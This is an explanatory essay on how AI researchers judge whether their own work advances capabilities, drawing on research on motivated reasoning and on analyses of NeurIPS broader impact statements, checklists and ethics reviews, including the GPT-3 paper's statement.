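# How AI researchers judge whether their own work advances capabilities, and what broader impact statements showed

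## What authors are asked to judge, and why they are the ones asked

AI researchers who publish their work often have to judge what effects it may have on the world, either in the paper itself or on an accompanying form. This self-assessment can be a broader impact statement, in which the authors discuss possible consequences for society. It can also be a paper checklist, with questions on research practice that authors answer with yes, no or not applicable when they submit. Some conferences add an ethics review, in which designated reviewers read papers that others have flagged for ethical concerns. Most papers never reach those reviewers, so the authors' own account is often the only one.

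A method that makes an AI system safer may also make it more powerful, which is especially awkward for researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. In an invented example, a team wants a language model to make fewer false statements, so it trains the model to check each step of an answer before giving it. On the team's test, the share of answers with a false statement falls from 20 to 12 per cent. Although the team did not set out to improve the model's mathematics or coding, it now solves 68 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 61, and writes better code.

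Capabilities are what an AI system can do across many tasks, whatever it is used for. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for safety researchers, give accuracy, reasoning and decision making on typical tasks as examples. The seven extra points in mathematics are a capability side effect, an increase in general capabilities that comes from research with some other stated aim, such as safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a capabilities externality. In their example, a researcher starting from model A can build model B, which is safer but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable, like the invented team's model.

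Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because accuracy is itself a capability. A model trained to express uncertainty might have made fewer false statements and still scored 61 in mathematics.

A team's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the team had not done the work, or had not published it. If a company would have released the same training method four months later, the team's contribution to capabilities is making the method available four months earlier, however large the gain from the method.

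### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether the invented paper advances capabilities may be asking whether this model became more capable, whether others will build on the result to make models more capable, or whether the effect is bad on balance. An honest author can answer "no" to one of these questions while the reader takes it as an answer to another.

Authors can measure whether their model became more capable by running ordinary tests on the versions from before and after their change. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring the effect on the safety goal, then on things that go along with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. But authors choose the tests, so they will miss any gain that appears only on tests nobody ran.

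*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes taking some of that choice away. It holds that no clean definition separates capability work from alignment work, which tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. A fund for alignment research would therefore pay only for projects whose measured correlation with a general capabilities component stays below a set limit. That component is the single axis that accounts for most of the variation when researchers score many models on many benchmarks. In the proposal's mathematics, a fund whose projects correlate fully with this component does more harm than no fund. The measurement would provide a check on judgments about existing models, but it would help little in predicting what other people will later do with a method.

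Authors have only some of the facts they need to judge whether others will build on their result. They know how much computing the method needs, whether it depends on special data and how easily someone could add it to a training run. The invented method needs little computing and no special data, which is a reason to expect others to use it. It is also a general-purpose method, meaning a technique, such as a training algorithm, that is not tied to any one application. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) consider the later uses of such work notoriously difficult to foresee, because one technique may serve a broad range of applications. Authors also cannot see other laboratories' unpublished work, so they can only guess at their counterfactual contribution.

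Whether the effect is bad on balance depends on views about AI as a whole, and authors have hardly any evidence on that question that others lack. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not hold that capabilities are bad in themselves. A more capable model may avoid some failures, but it may also do more damage if it acts destructively or if someone directs it to. Even a pure gain in alignment could turn out to be good or bad. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment techniques make AI predictable and useful, so without them catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, perhaps in many cases practically impossible. The paper concedes that this argument rests on a few specific techniques. Still, it means that two teams with identical measurements could reach opposite verdicts, because one fears misuse more than loss of control, or because only one would accept a month of faster progress in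 exchange for a modest gain in safety.

### Why ask the authors at all

The argument for asking authors rests mostly on their knowledge. Prunkl and colleagues argue that AI researchers know their own work and field in depth, so they are in a good position to anticipate applications and spot technical limits and risks. Regulation also tends to lag well behind a disruptive technology, so a warning from researchers at the research stage gives everyone else more time to respond.

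Authors can also act on what they find. The invented team could try the calibration approach, delay its code or choose a different next project. How much freedom it has depends on when it is asked. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers submit to conferences after the research is complete, whereas funders and the boards that vet research on human subjects step in much earlier. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says more bluntly that computer scientists usually think about bad outcomes in hindsight, for instance after a venue requires an ethics statement, and that by then it is too late to change course. That seems slightly too strong for a capability side effect, since a team that has finished its experiments can still decide what to release.

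Most researchers do not seem to consider the unintended consequences of their work unless prompted. *That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) reports on interviews with 20 computer science researchers, who generally thought it important to consider such consequences but rarely did so. The main barriers were the lack of any formal process and an academic culture that puts fast progress and publication first. The sample is small, but the finding supports a rule requiring authors to think about consequences, and it is also a reason to expect less from that thinking.

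There are several reasons to doubt authors' answers. Careers depend on papers, so an author facing a deadline will work on the experiments instead of the impact statement if the statement hardly affects acceptance. Prunkl and colleagues expect authors to dwell on minor risks, or on risks that do not threaten their own organisation. They consider researchers in companies particularly exposed to this pressure, because an employer may want to play down a risk for commercial or legal reasons. A safety researcher may also have chosen the field to make AI less dangerous, which makes it hard to admit that a project did the opposite.

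Finally, authors see only part of what happens to their work. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) reports that Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student who worked on a computer vision algorithm, learned of a military use for it from a member of the military at a conference, who told him how excited he was about using it to analyse drone footage. Redmon then included a note on researchers' responsibility for harm in his next paper on the algorithm.

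Researchers in other fields have run into the same limit. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder required nanoscience applicants to list possible environmental, health and societal impacts. Very few addressed environmental impacts, none addressed future societal impacts, and most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

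### Motivated reasoning, lying and ignorance

Career, funding and attachment to their work can bias researchers' judgement even when they are honest. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes how people search their memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and use them to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they cannot build one, they give up the conclusion. They do not realise that they have consulted only part of what they know, and that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

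The invented team could write a statement that looks quite respectable and is true in every sentence. The authors recall that mathematics scores are rising everywhere, that a rival group is probably close to the same method, and that their paper is about false statements. They do not recall that an engineer from a large laboratory asked for the code.

A liar, by contrast, knows that the side effect is large and conceals it. Readers may be unable to tell a liar from a motivated reasoner by the text alone, since, as *Motivated explanation* notes, a show of objectivity can accompany both deliberate deception and unwitting self-deception. An author may also misjudge the side effect out of ignorance, without wishing for a particular answer. Someone who has never thought about how laboratories adopt new training methods may overestimate the effect as easily as underestimate it, and information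 should help. It may help a motivated reasoner less, because they can use new facts to support the same conclusion.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research, reports that motivated reasoning seems particularly common where information is ambiguous. If that holds for researchers, they should have less room for it when reading a benchmark score than when forecasting what others will do, and the most room when judging whether the good outweighs the harm. The review also warns against inferring motives from results. What people want to be true is often what they already believed, so an author who rates a side effect as small may be following a prior belief formed in good faith. Experiments on how authors rate their own papers partly avoid this problem, but it remains when the only evidence is a single impact statement.

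The bias has remedies, but one of them may come too late for authors. Kunda reviews experiments in which people made fewer errors when they expected to justify their judgements to others, for instance when judging guilt in a simulated murder trial. This helped only if they knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. An author who first sees the question on the submission form has already been looking at the evidence for months, though a mock trial is very different from a research project.

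### The proposal of 2018

Twelve computer scientists in the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, brought wide attention to the idea that reviewers should make authors discuss harm. Their paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted as a blog entry in March 2018, recommended what they called a small change to peer review. Reviewers should require papers and grant proposals to consider rigorously all reasonable broader impacts, positive and negative. Authors already advertised the positive impacts, so in practice the change would add discussion of the negative ones.

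They challenged the assumption that computing research is beneficial by default. They compared the field to a medical profession that writes only about the benefits of a treatment and ignores its side effects. In their example, a proposal for home-care robots lists lower costs and an end to repetitive tasks as benefits but leaves out the people who now earn a living from those tasks.

The proposal from Hecht and colleagues was stricter than the word "small" suggests. Authors had to support their claims about harm, preferably with references. As a first threshold for which harms were reasonable to include, the proposal suggested any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. If the work was likely to have a net negative impact, authors should describe technologies or policies that could offset it. If they could not make that case, reviewers should be very critical of a grant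 proposal. A conference should still publish a paper in that position, but many papers that left out their harms would face rejection for misrepresenting their impact. The community should also count a persistent record of antisocial research against a researcher in hiring and promotion.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how a technology will be used. Their best reply was that authors often justify their research with claims about future benefits, which are just as uncertain. This reply applies to the invented team, which cannot promise that its method will make later models safer and then say the future is unknowable when someone asks about capabilities.

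Their other reply, that many uses are foreseeable, is weaker here. Most of their examples are applications, such as driverless vehicles and social media. Their closest example to a general-purpose method is storage and graphics processors, where they name harm to privacy and count the new capabilities as a benefit.

In 2018, one commenter quoted by Axios protested that engineers are not philosophers and lack the tools for the task. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student who worked on tracking people across cameras, said that bad actors can always misuse new technologies and that researchers cannot control them. His objection was about control and does not show that uses are hard to foresee. Axios easily named two for his work: mass surveillance by a government and a mother's search for a lost child.

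Even alignment researchers still tend to assume that their work is beneficial. *Position* (2026), a paper addressed to them, criticises their habit of treating "alignment" as good by definition, although a malicious actor could use the same methods to turn a model into a censorship tool.

Hecht and colleagues also predicted that some authors would paste in boilerplate, but they thought this would be better than the status quo, in which papers almost never discussed negative impacts. Two years later, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required its authors to write an impact statement.

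## NeurIPS 2020: an impact statement in every paper

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the world's largest AI conferences. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every submission to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". The conference received more than 9,000 papers and published 1,898, so anyone can read what a large part of the field wrote about its own work that year. Most of the authors had probably never written such a statement before.

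### What NeurIPS asked for

The program chairs, who oversee paper selection, explained that the field's influence on society had grown. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the chairs wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" alongside the benefits. Advancing capabilities as a side effect fits neither description. If another laboratory adopts a training method and gets a stronger model a few months earlier, nobody has misused the method and nothing has failed. The phrase "future societal consequences" was broad enough to include this effect, but an author could follow the chairs' explanation carefully and never think of it.

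In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) let them write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The exemption is easy to justify for theoretical work, since a proof about the speed of an algorithm may have no consequence worth a paragraph. Generality is a weaker reason, since a general-purpose method often has no particular application because it has so many possible ones, and a method that improves many systems at once may have a large effect on capabilities. The invented team, whose training method reduces false statements and also raises mathematics scores, could have claimed the exemption for general work in good faith.

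The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors could write as much as they liked without cutting an experiment, so the main demand on them was time.

It was less clear to authors whether a weak impact statement could get a paper rejected. NeurIPS assured them that it would not reject a paper solely because of this section. But it warned in its call for papers that it might reject a submission on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for instance if the work's main purpose was to cause harm. The warning was about the research rather than the statement, so it did not contradict the assurance, but an author in a hurry could mistake either one for the whole policy.

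NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers to answer yes, no or partially to whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact. The guidelines set no standard for "adequately" beyond a reminder that authors should discuss positive and negative outcomes. Reviewers also had to say whether the submission raised ethical concerns. This answer was not supposed to affect their rating, but it could send the paper to ethics specialists. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, Michael Littman, speaking for the conference, said such a paper would need a positive assessment from the specialists as well. He said norms for the statements were "not yet well established" and that he expected them to form over the next several conferences.

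According to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to the ethics advisers. It rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes NeurIPS as unable to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the call for papers or the four rejections.

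NeurIPS gave authors little help with writing the statements. It referred them to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI and one paper as an example. It also supplied partial sentences that authors could quickly complete to describe a positive impact, a negative consequence and the result of a system's failure.

### Length and opt-outs

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers and matched them with the authors' subject areas, countries and types of employer. Ashurst had helped write the guide that NeurIPS recommended, so she had some stake in the rule, although that matters less for counts than for judgements of quality. The dataset leaves out rejected papers, whose statements may have differed.

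The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was 138, because a few authors wrote a great deal and pulled the mean up. The shortest statements consist of the words "Not applicable". Authors in applied fields wrote more and opted out less often than theorists did:

| Subject area | Accepted papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
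| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

The share of opt-outs varies only from 7 to 11 per cent, depending on how many ambiguous statements are included. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the remaining 361 statements by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous, for example because some implied that a statement was not applicable and then mentioned real applications. They counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10 per cent. The other 176 papers with 60 words or fewer count as having a statement, although an author can do little more than name a concern at that length.

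The length of impact statements also varied widely among applied papers. Statements averaged 265 words in health papers and 255 in computational biology papers. They averaged only 166 in computer vision papers, although the field's uses in surveillance and drone warfare had been part of the public debate in 2018. Perhaps medical researchers are more used to writing about risk, but the word counts are not enough to confirm that.

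Authors opted out in 7 per cent of the papers written entirely in industry and 11 per cent of those written entirely in universities. Prunkl and colleagues had expected company researchers to be under particular pressure to play down risks, but these rates show no sign of it. However, the industry figure represents only eight papers, and a company could easily avoid an awkward subject by approving a long statement about a minor one. The comparison also leaves out the papers with authors from both industry and universities, which were about a third of the total.

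Ashurst and colleagues compared how much attention authors gave to good and bad effects by counting synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation". They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and left out negated uses. The average statement contained 4.6 positive terms and 3.6 negative ones, along with 1.3 terms for strengths and 0.6 for limitations. Positive terms appeared in 90 per cent of statements and negative terms in 80 per cent.

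They call this a crude proxy. An author can describe a benefit, such as a method being useful in hospitals, without using any word on the list, so the real tilt towards benefits could be larger. The half-finished sentences from NeurIPS also include the words "positive" and "negative", so an author who copied them scored on both counts without much thought. The gap of 4.6 to 3.6 is modest. It is consistent with authors preferring to write about benefits, but it does not show that they concealed harms they knew about.

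### How hard the authors tried

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had approached the impact statement. Their anonymous online survey received 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Of these 37, 31 said the co-authors had written the statement without outside help. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on it, and nearly half had not found it challenging.

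More than three-quarters of submitters believed that the statement had played no part in the decision on their paper. Almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, yet 43 per cent were confident or very confident that theirs was. This confidence is hard to explain unless they assumed that almost any statement would be accepted.

Some respondents were scornful. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Others felt unqualified, or worked on theory so far from any application that the exercise seemed speculative. Some supporters thought the most valuable part was having to think the matter through. When asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 44 per cent of respondents agreed and 56 per cent did not.

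Abuhamad and Rheault recruited their very small sample through mailing lists, chat groups and social media. People with strong opinions for or against the rule were probably more likely to answer, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that most authors spent less than two hours on the statement is easier to believe because it fits the length of the statements.

The survey also suggests that some statements were thin because authors saw no reason to try, which is a simpler explanation than motivated reasoning. In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, expecting to have to justify a judgement reduced errors. Submitters had little such expectation, since most of those surveyed thought that the statement would count for nothing.

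So "perfunctory" seems a fair description of the typical effort, but a less fair judgement of what authors can do. NeurIPS had told theorists that they could write "not applicable", but 75 per cent of them wrote more than that. Authors who did not opt out averaged 184 words, close to the 191 words of the statement in NeurIPS's recommended example, which was the only model they had. It was also the first year, with no reward for a good statement and hardly any earlier ones to learn from. In the survey, 92 per cent said that examples would have helped them most.

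Authors also understood the task in different ways. Ashurst and colleagues found that some covered only positive impacts, and others only effects on their own technical field. Some considered only impacts that their work would newly introduce, or only those within about the next six months. One possible cause is confusion with grant applications, where funders use the phrase "broader impact" mainly to ask about public benefit. Authors with several of these readings would leave out a capability side effect, because it may take years to appear and they can argue that faster progress is nothing new.

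Effort alone would not have solved this, because an author who has never heard anyone describe faster AI progress as a possible harm may spend a whole day on the statement and still not think of it. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020), which studied preprints of NeurIPS papers before the conference, stresses that projecting risks, failures and harms is far from trivial.

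### Capability gains counted as benefits

Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted the contents of a sample of 300 statements into themes. Bias came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent and effects on labour in 6 per cent. Efficiency, meaning that a method needs less computing, data or time for the same result, came up more often than any of these concerns, in 30 per cent. Generalizability, meaning that a method works beyond the data or tasks in the paper, came up in 15.3 per cent and accuracy in 12.7 per cent. Authors mostly presented efficiency, generalizability and accuracy as benefits.

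For capability side effects, this is the most important finding from 2020. Accuracy and generalizability are capabilities, or close to it, and efficiency lets a developer get more capability for the same money. Roughly 90 of the 300 statements mention efficiency, so their authors had noticed this kind of effect. Most listed it as a benefit and seem to have felt no need to argue the point. The invented team could likewise have listed its seven extra points in mathematics as a benefit.

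Whether a gain in efficiency is good depends on how people use it. If a method halves the computing needed for a training run, one laboratory may save half its electricity, while another keeps its budget and trains a larger model. An author who expects only savings will list an environmental benefit, but one who expects larger models has to consider what those models will do, which takes much longer to discuss.

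In the authors' defence, most of the papers had nothing to do with the most powerful models of the time, and a faster algorithm for a standard statistical problem may only save people time. The percentages also measure how often a theme came up, not how carefully authors thought about it. Still, when authors treat a gain in capabilities as good without giving a reason, a reader cannot tell whether they judged this carefully or assumed it out of habit.

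The conference encouraged the habit. NeurIPS told reviewers to look for significance among a paper's strengths, and suggested judging it partly by how much other researchers and practitioners would use the ideas or be influenced by them. The question about negative implications came nine questions later on the same form. A reviewer who expected a method to spread quickly through the industry would therefore record this as a strength, and no question on the form was about whether the spread might also be a drawback.

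*Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examines the NeurIPS impact statements from research on attacks against machine learning systems. It points out that such attacks can protect people from surveillance, so making a system robust to them does not benefit everyone.

Ashurst and colleagues list the 30 most common words about society in the statements. The list includes "privacy", "bias", "fairness" and "safety", but no word for the pace of AI development. This is only weak evidence that the statements overlooked pace, because concern about it has no standard vocabulary and a word count could easily miss it. A long statement by well-informed authors is a better place to look for that concern.

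### The statement in the GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) has the longest statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, more than 25 times the average. Some of its authors had worked mainly on the questions the statement covers. The paper introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and won one of the conference's best paper awards. Its authors were as likely as any in 2020 to have the time and knowledge for a full self-assessment.

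The discussion in the version posted in May 2020 begins with possible misuses, including misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays. Brown and colleagues then consider who might attempt them. They had been following forums where people discuss disinformation and malware. They saw much talk of misuse there after GPT-2, the previous model, was released in 2019, but had since seen few experiments and no successful deployments. State-backed groups do not plan in public, so Brown and colleagues consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations. Brown and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was not immediate, but that more reliable models could change this. Hecht and colleagues had wanted authors to support their claims about harm, and Brown and colleagues do so unusually well here.

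To test for fairness, Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. For 83 per cent of them, it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with one for a woman. They also had seven models of different sizes write about racial groups. In five of them, the words that appeared with "Black" had the lowest sentiment score of any group. Words such as "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. Brown and colleagues call these findings preliminary and do not claim to have found every bias.

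The part on energy is short. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing work, compared with tens for a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Once trained, the model can produce 100 pages of text using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents.

The authors do not consider anywhere in this discussion whether their paper would speed up AI development in general. They come closest in the part on misuse, where they suspect that AI researchers will eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to be more interesting to malicious actors. They write as if these models will arrive in any case, and do not mention their own contribution to them. In the part on energy, they similarly expect algorithmic progress to make models more efficient "naturally".

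"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, contained most of the material needed for such a discussion. Its overview of earlier work lists language models of the same basic kind with 1.5, 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was about ten times larger than the last. Models of another kind, which use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, had already reached 100 billion. The paper reports that performance on many tasks rose fairly smoothly as models grew a thousandfold, which was probably its most useful result for a laboratory deciding whether to pay for a much larger model. Its limitations section also lists promising ways to improve on GPT-3, including objectives learned from humans, reinforcement learning and the addition of images.

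A paragraph on acceleration would not necessarily have reflected badly on the paper. Several groups were already building larger models every year, so the authors could have argued that someone else would soon have published a similar result. A critic could have replied that the largest earlier model of the same kind had only about a tenth as many parameters, and that even a year's difference matters. They would have been disagreeing about the paper's counterfactual contribution. Authors at OpenAI probably knew more than most people about how quickly others might follow.

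The third of four NeurIPS reviewers of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) foresaw the effect, predicting that the work would "spark yet another wave of advances in NLP" (natural language processing). These might be harder tests or cheaper ways to reach the same results. The reviewer listed this prediction under strengths, along with the "thorough broader impact statement". The reviewer also noted that only a few major players had the resources to reproduce the work. That limited who could follow directly but did not rule out a race among those few.

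Another reviewer thought the impact section of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) could have been a great NeurIPS paper in itself. In its meta-review, which sums up the case for acceptance, NeurIPS mentioned one ethical concern, that a large language model can attract malicious actors, and concluded that the authors had addressed it thoroughly.

It was possible to foresee the acceleration in 2020, since a reviewer who had only the paper did so within weeks. The authors may have thought of it too and left it out because NeurIPS had not asked about it, or because they considered faster progress to be good. They also had little to gain by raising the subject, since they worked at a company whose business is building such models. The text does not show which reason applied, and it would be unfair to assume the worst of people who had looked so hard for other harms. But it does show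 that a self-assessment can be long, honest and well researched and still leave out a capability effect that a reader considers evident.

### Which predictions came true

Prunkl and colleagues listed possible benefits and harms of the rule, based on experience with ethics boards and research funders. They finished their paper in January 2021, before anyone had analysed the full set of statements. The list was partly prediction, but they already knew that some referees had complained on social media about the quality of the statements. Ashurst worked on both this paper and the later analysis, so she was partly checking her own forecasts.

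| Possible effect | Evidence from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Authors foresee impacts better | Untested, since nobody compared statements with later events |
| Researchers and policymakers act earlier | No evidence in the statements |
| Authors reflect more | Some: 90% wrote a statement, and some survey respondents valued the thinking |
| The field sees which issues it shares and works with outsiders | Some: common themes emerged, and about 16% of surveyed submitters had outside support |
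| Statements are of poor quality | Yes, for many |
| Ethics becomes trivial | Possibly, if that is why so many statements are very short |
| Researchers resent the task | Yes, for some of those surveyed |
| Statements create a false sense of security | Untested |
| The rule sends unintended messages | Untested |
| The field becomes polarised | Opinion was split, but similarly in universities and companies |

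Fears about the quality of the statements came true more clearly than hopes about foresight, but quality is also much easier to check within a year. Testing whether authors anticipate impacts well would require comparing their statements with what had happened five or ten years later.

Prunkl and colleagues also named likely causes of poor statements, though the evidence for them is uneven. They expected authors under deadline pressure to prioritise the paper over the statement, and the survey supports this. They also expected motivated reasoning to lead authors to leave gaps and understate risks. That could explain why the statements emphasised benefits, but so could confusion with grant applications or NeurIPS's practice of treating influence as a strength.

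Some of their suggested remedies were modest, such as example statements, prizes for good ones and a pool of ethics experts for authors to consult. They also considered letting reviewers reject papers with unsatisfactory statements. This would have given authors a strong reason to try, but it would have been risky while nobody agreed on what a satisfactory statement was. They also suggested looking for ways to reduce the legal and reputational harm of admitting a risk. That could matter a good deal for capability side effects, because a safety researcher who reports one may seem to be confessing that the project failed.

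NeurIPS kept the rule for only one conference, which was too short to find out whether statements would improve. For 2021, new program chairs replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Littman had expected the norms to take several conferences to form.

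## Checklists since 2021 and the exemption for general-purpose methods

The checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2021 turned the impact statement into one question among many, alongside questions about limitations, code and research on human subjects. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the program chairs that year, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they put the questions in the paper template so that authors would think about responsible research early on. Authors did not have to give reasons for their answers.

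Authors no longer had to write about impacts, and any discussion they included had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts first. Authors could instead use the ninth page for another experiment, which would probably do more to get the paper accepted.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also promised to tell reviewers to reward, not punish, authors for being open about limitations and negative impacts. This could reassure a safety researcher with a capability side effect to report. But an author who kept quiet risked little, because answering "no" on the checklist was not grounds for rejection.

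The chairs' examples of negative impacts included disinformation, surveillance, unfairness and loss of privacy. The chairs mentioned training huge models only because of its effect on the environment.

### What authors wrote when they had a choice

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 NeurIPS papers for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent in 2020. The search may have missed some discussions. To check, they read twelve of the other 1,566 papers and found none, but the sample was so small that a fifth of the 1,566 could still have had one. Even then, fewer than half of all the 2021 papers would have discussed societal impact.

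They then read a random sample of 231 statements closely. NeurIPS had told authors to focus on negative impacts, but 36 per cent of the statements discussed positive ones too, and some discussed only those. Most of these statements listed both benefits and harms without saying which were greater. Only two claimed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

When authors wrote about harm, they tended to attribute it to something outside their own work. In 14 per cent of the statements, they described malicious users, who might for instance make deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). In 18 per cent, they warned against using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose. Roughly another 8 per cent said that theoretical work has no societal impact.

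Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 11 per cent of the statements and carried one out in 2.2 per cent, which is five papers. In one of the five, the authors were concerned about the environmental harm from training transformers, the type of model behind today's language models, and offered an algorithm that needs much less computing. Like other gains in efficiency, this could also lead to larger models, so the remedy may also advance capabilities. The current NeurIPS template, for 2026, also lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among possible ways to mitigate harm.

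Many authors passed the responsibility on. Some asked practitioners to take care without saying how, and others left it to future research. Authors also commonly argued that their paper merely shared the problems of its subfield. Liu and colleagues give the example of a paper on clustering (sorting data into groups), whose authors concede that such methods can raise problems of fairness and privacy but do not expect their paper to add any harm "beyond what is already known".

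This argument is mistaken because a paper can increase the amount of harm without introducing a new kind, for example by making a familiar harm 10 per cent more common. The mistake matters especially for capability side effects, because faster progress in AI is one of the most familiar effects of machine learning research, and an author who reports only new kinds of harm will never report it.

Liu and colleagues suspect that writing such statements may even strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are beyond their control. They did not test this, which would be hard to do from the statements alone.

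### What authors promised ethics reviewers

Liu and colleagues also read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. The reviewers mostly raised concerns about bias, questionable datasets, privacy and surveillance, or asked for missing documents such as approval for research on people. They asked authors to add material in 64 reviews and to remove material in only six.

Ethics reviewers sometimes used the subfield argument themselves, noting in 14 reviews that a problem belonged to a wider area of research. One wrote that a paper on generating images "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem" because it advances the state of the art. Another said of similar work that the risk of misuse was not unique to it and should not prevent acceptance. A few reviewers were less lenient. When one group of authors defended their method's need for a lot of data by pointing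 out that every other approach has the same need, the ethics reviewer replied that this did not address the core issue.

Authors accepted some or all of the suggestions in 56 of the 96 reviews, or 58.3 per cent. Other percentages in the paper imply that authors replied to only 56 reviews, so it seems that they agreed to something every time they replied, and left the other 40 reviews without a public answer rather than rejecting them.

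It is less clear how much this agreement meant. Authors replied before the final decision, when they had a strong reason to agree, and agreeing to "some" suggestions could mean promising to add one sentence. NeurIPS checked the changes only when acceptance depended on them. Another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that never became public, and their authors may have been less willing to agree.

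In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what authors do after peer review. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejected papers and their reviews. They found 446 papers that a reviewer had flagged for ethical concerns, that had been rejected or withdrawn, and that their authors later submitted or posted elsewhere. They then compared the old and new versions of each paper.

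In 217 cases the authors changed nothing relevant to the concern. In another 153 they mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a passage on limitations. These two groups make up 83 per cent of the cases. In the remaining 76 the authors changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people or by adding a safety evaluation. When Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full, they often found partial concessions in the authors' replies that were missing from the later version.

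The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of ethics review. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag. Nishi and colleagues asked 25 researchers for interviews about their reasons, and only three agreed. One of them called peer review "really about an editorial process". That description fits the timing of review, which comes after the experiments are finished, when rewriting a paragraph takes much less work than repeating them.

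### What the 2026 rules leave out

NeurIPS has since made its checklist stricter in some ways. The 2026 template requires one or two sentences of justification for every answer, even "N/A", and NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review. The template's question on broader impacts is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts, but in the guidelines on its website, NeurIPS asks only about negative ones.

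The passage that matters for capability side effects is in the notes below the question. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and it asks authors to point out a harm if there is "a direct path" to it. For example, someone who improves the quality of generative models may reasonably point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. But someone who develops a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks (adjusting their parameters during training) need not point out that people could use it to train deepfake models faster.

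The second example explicitly excuses authors from mentioning only one remote harm, but its reasoning, like the 2020 exemption for general work, applies to general capability gains as a whole. When a method has wider effects, its path to any one harm is less direct, so its author is required to say less.

Authors may still discuss faster progress, which could easily fit under NeurIPS's request to consider harms that arise when a technology works as intended. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) also lists areas of particular concern, including safety, security, surveillance, discrimination and the environment. The safety section covers foreseeable situations in which people could use a technology to injure or kill, including through side effects. The pace of AI development is not one of the areas, so an author who works through the list will probably not think of it.

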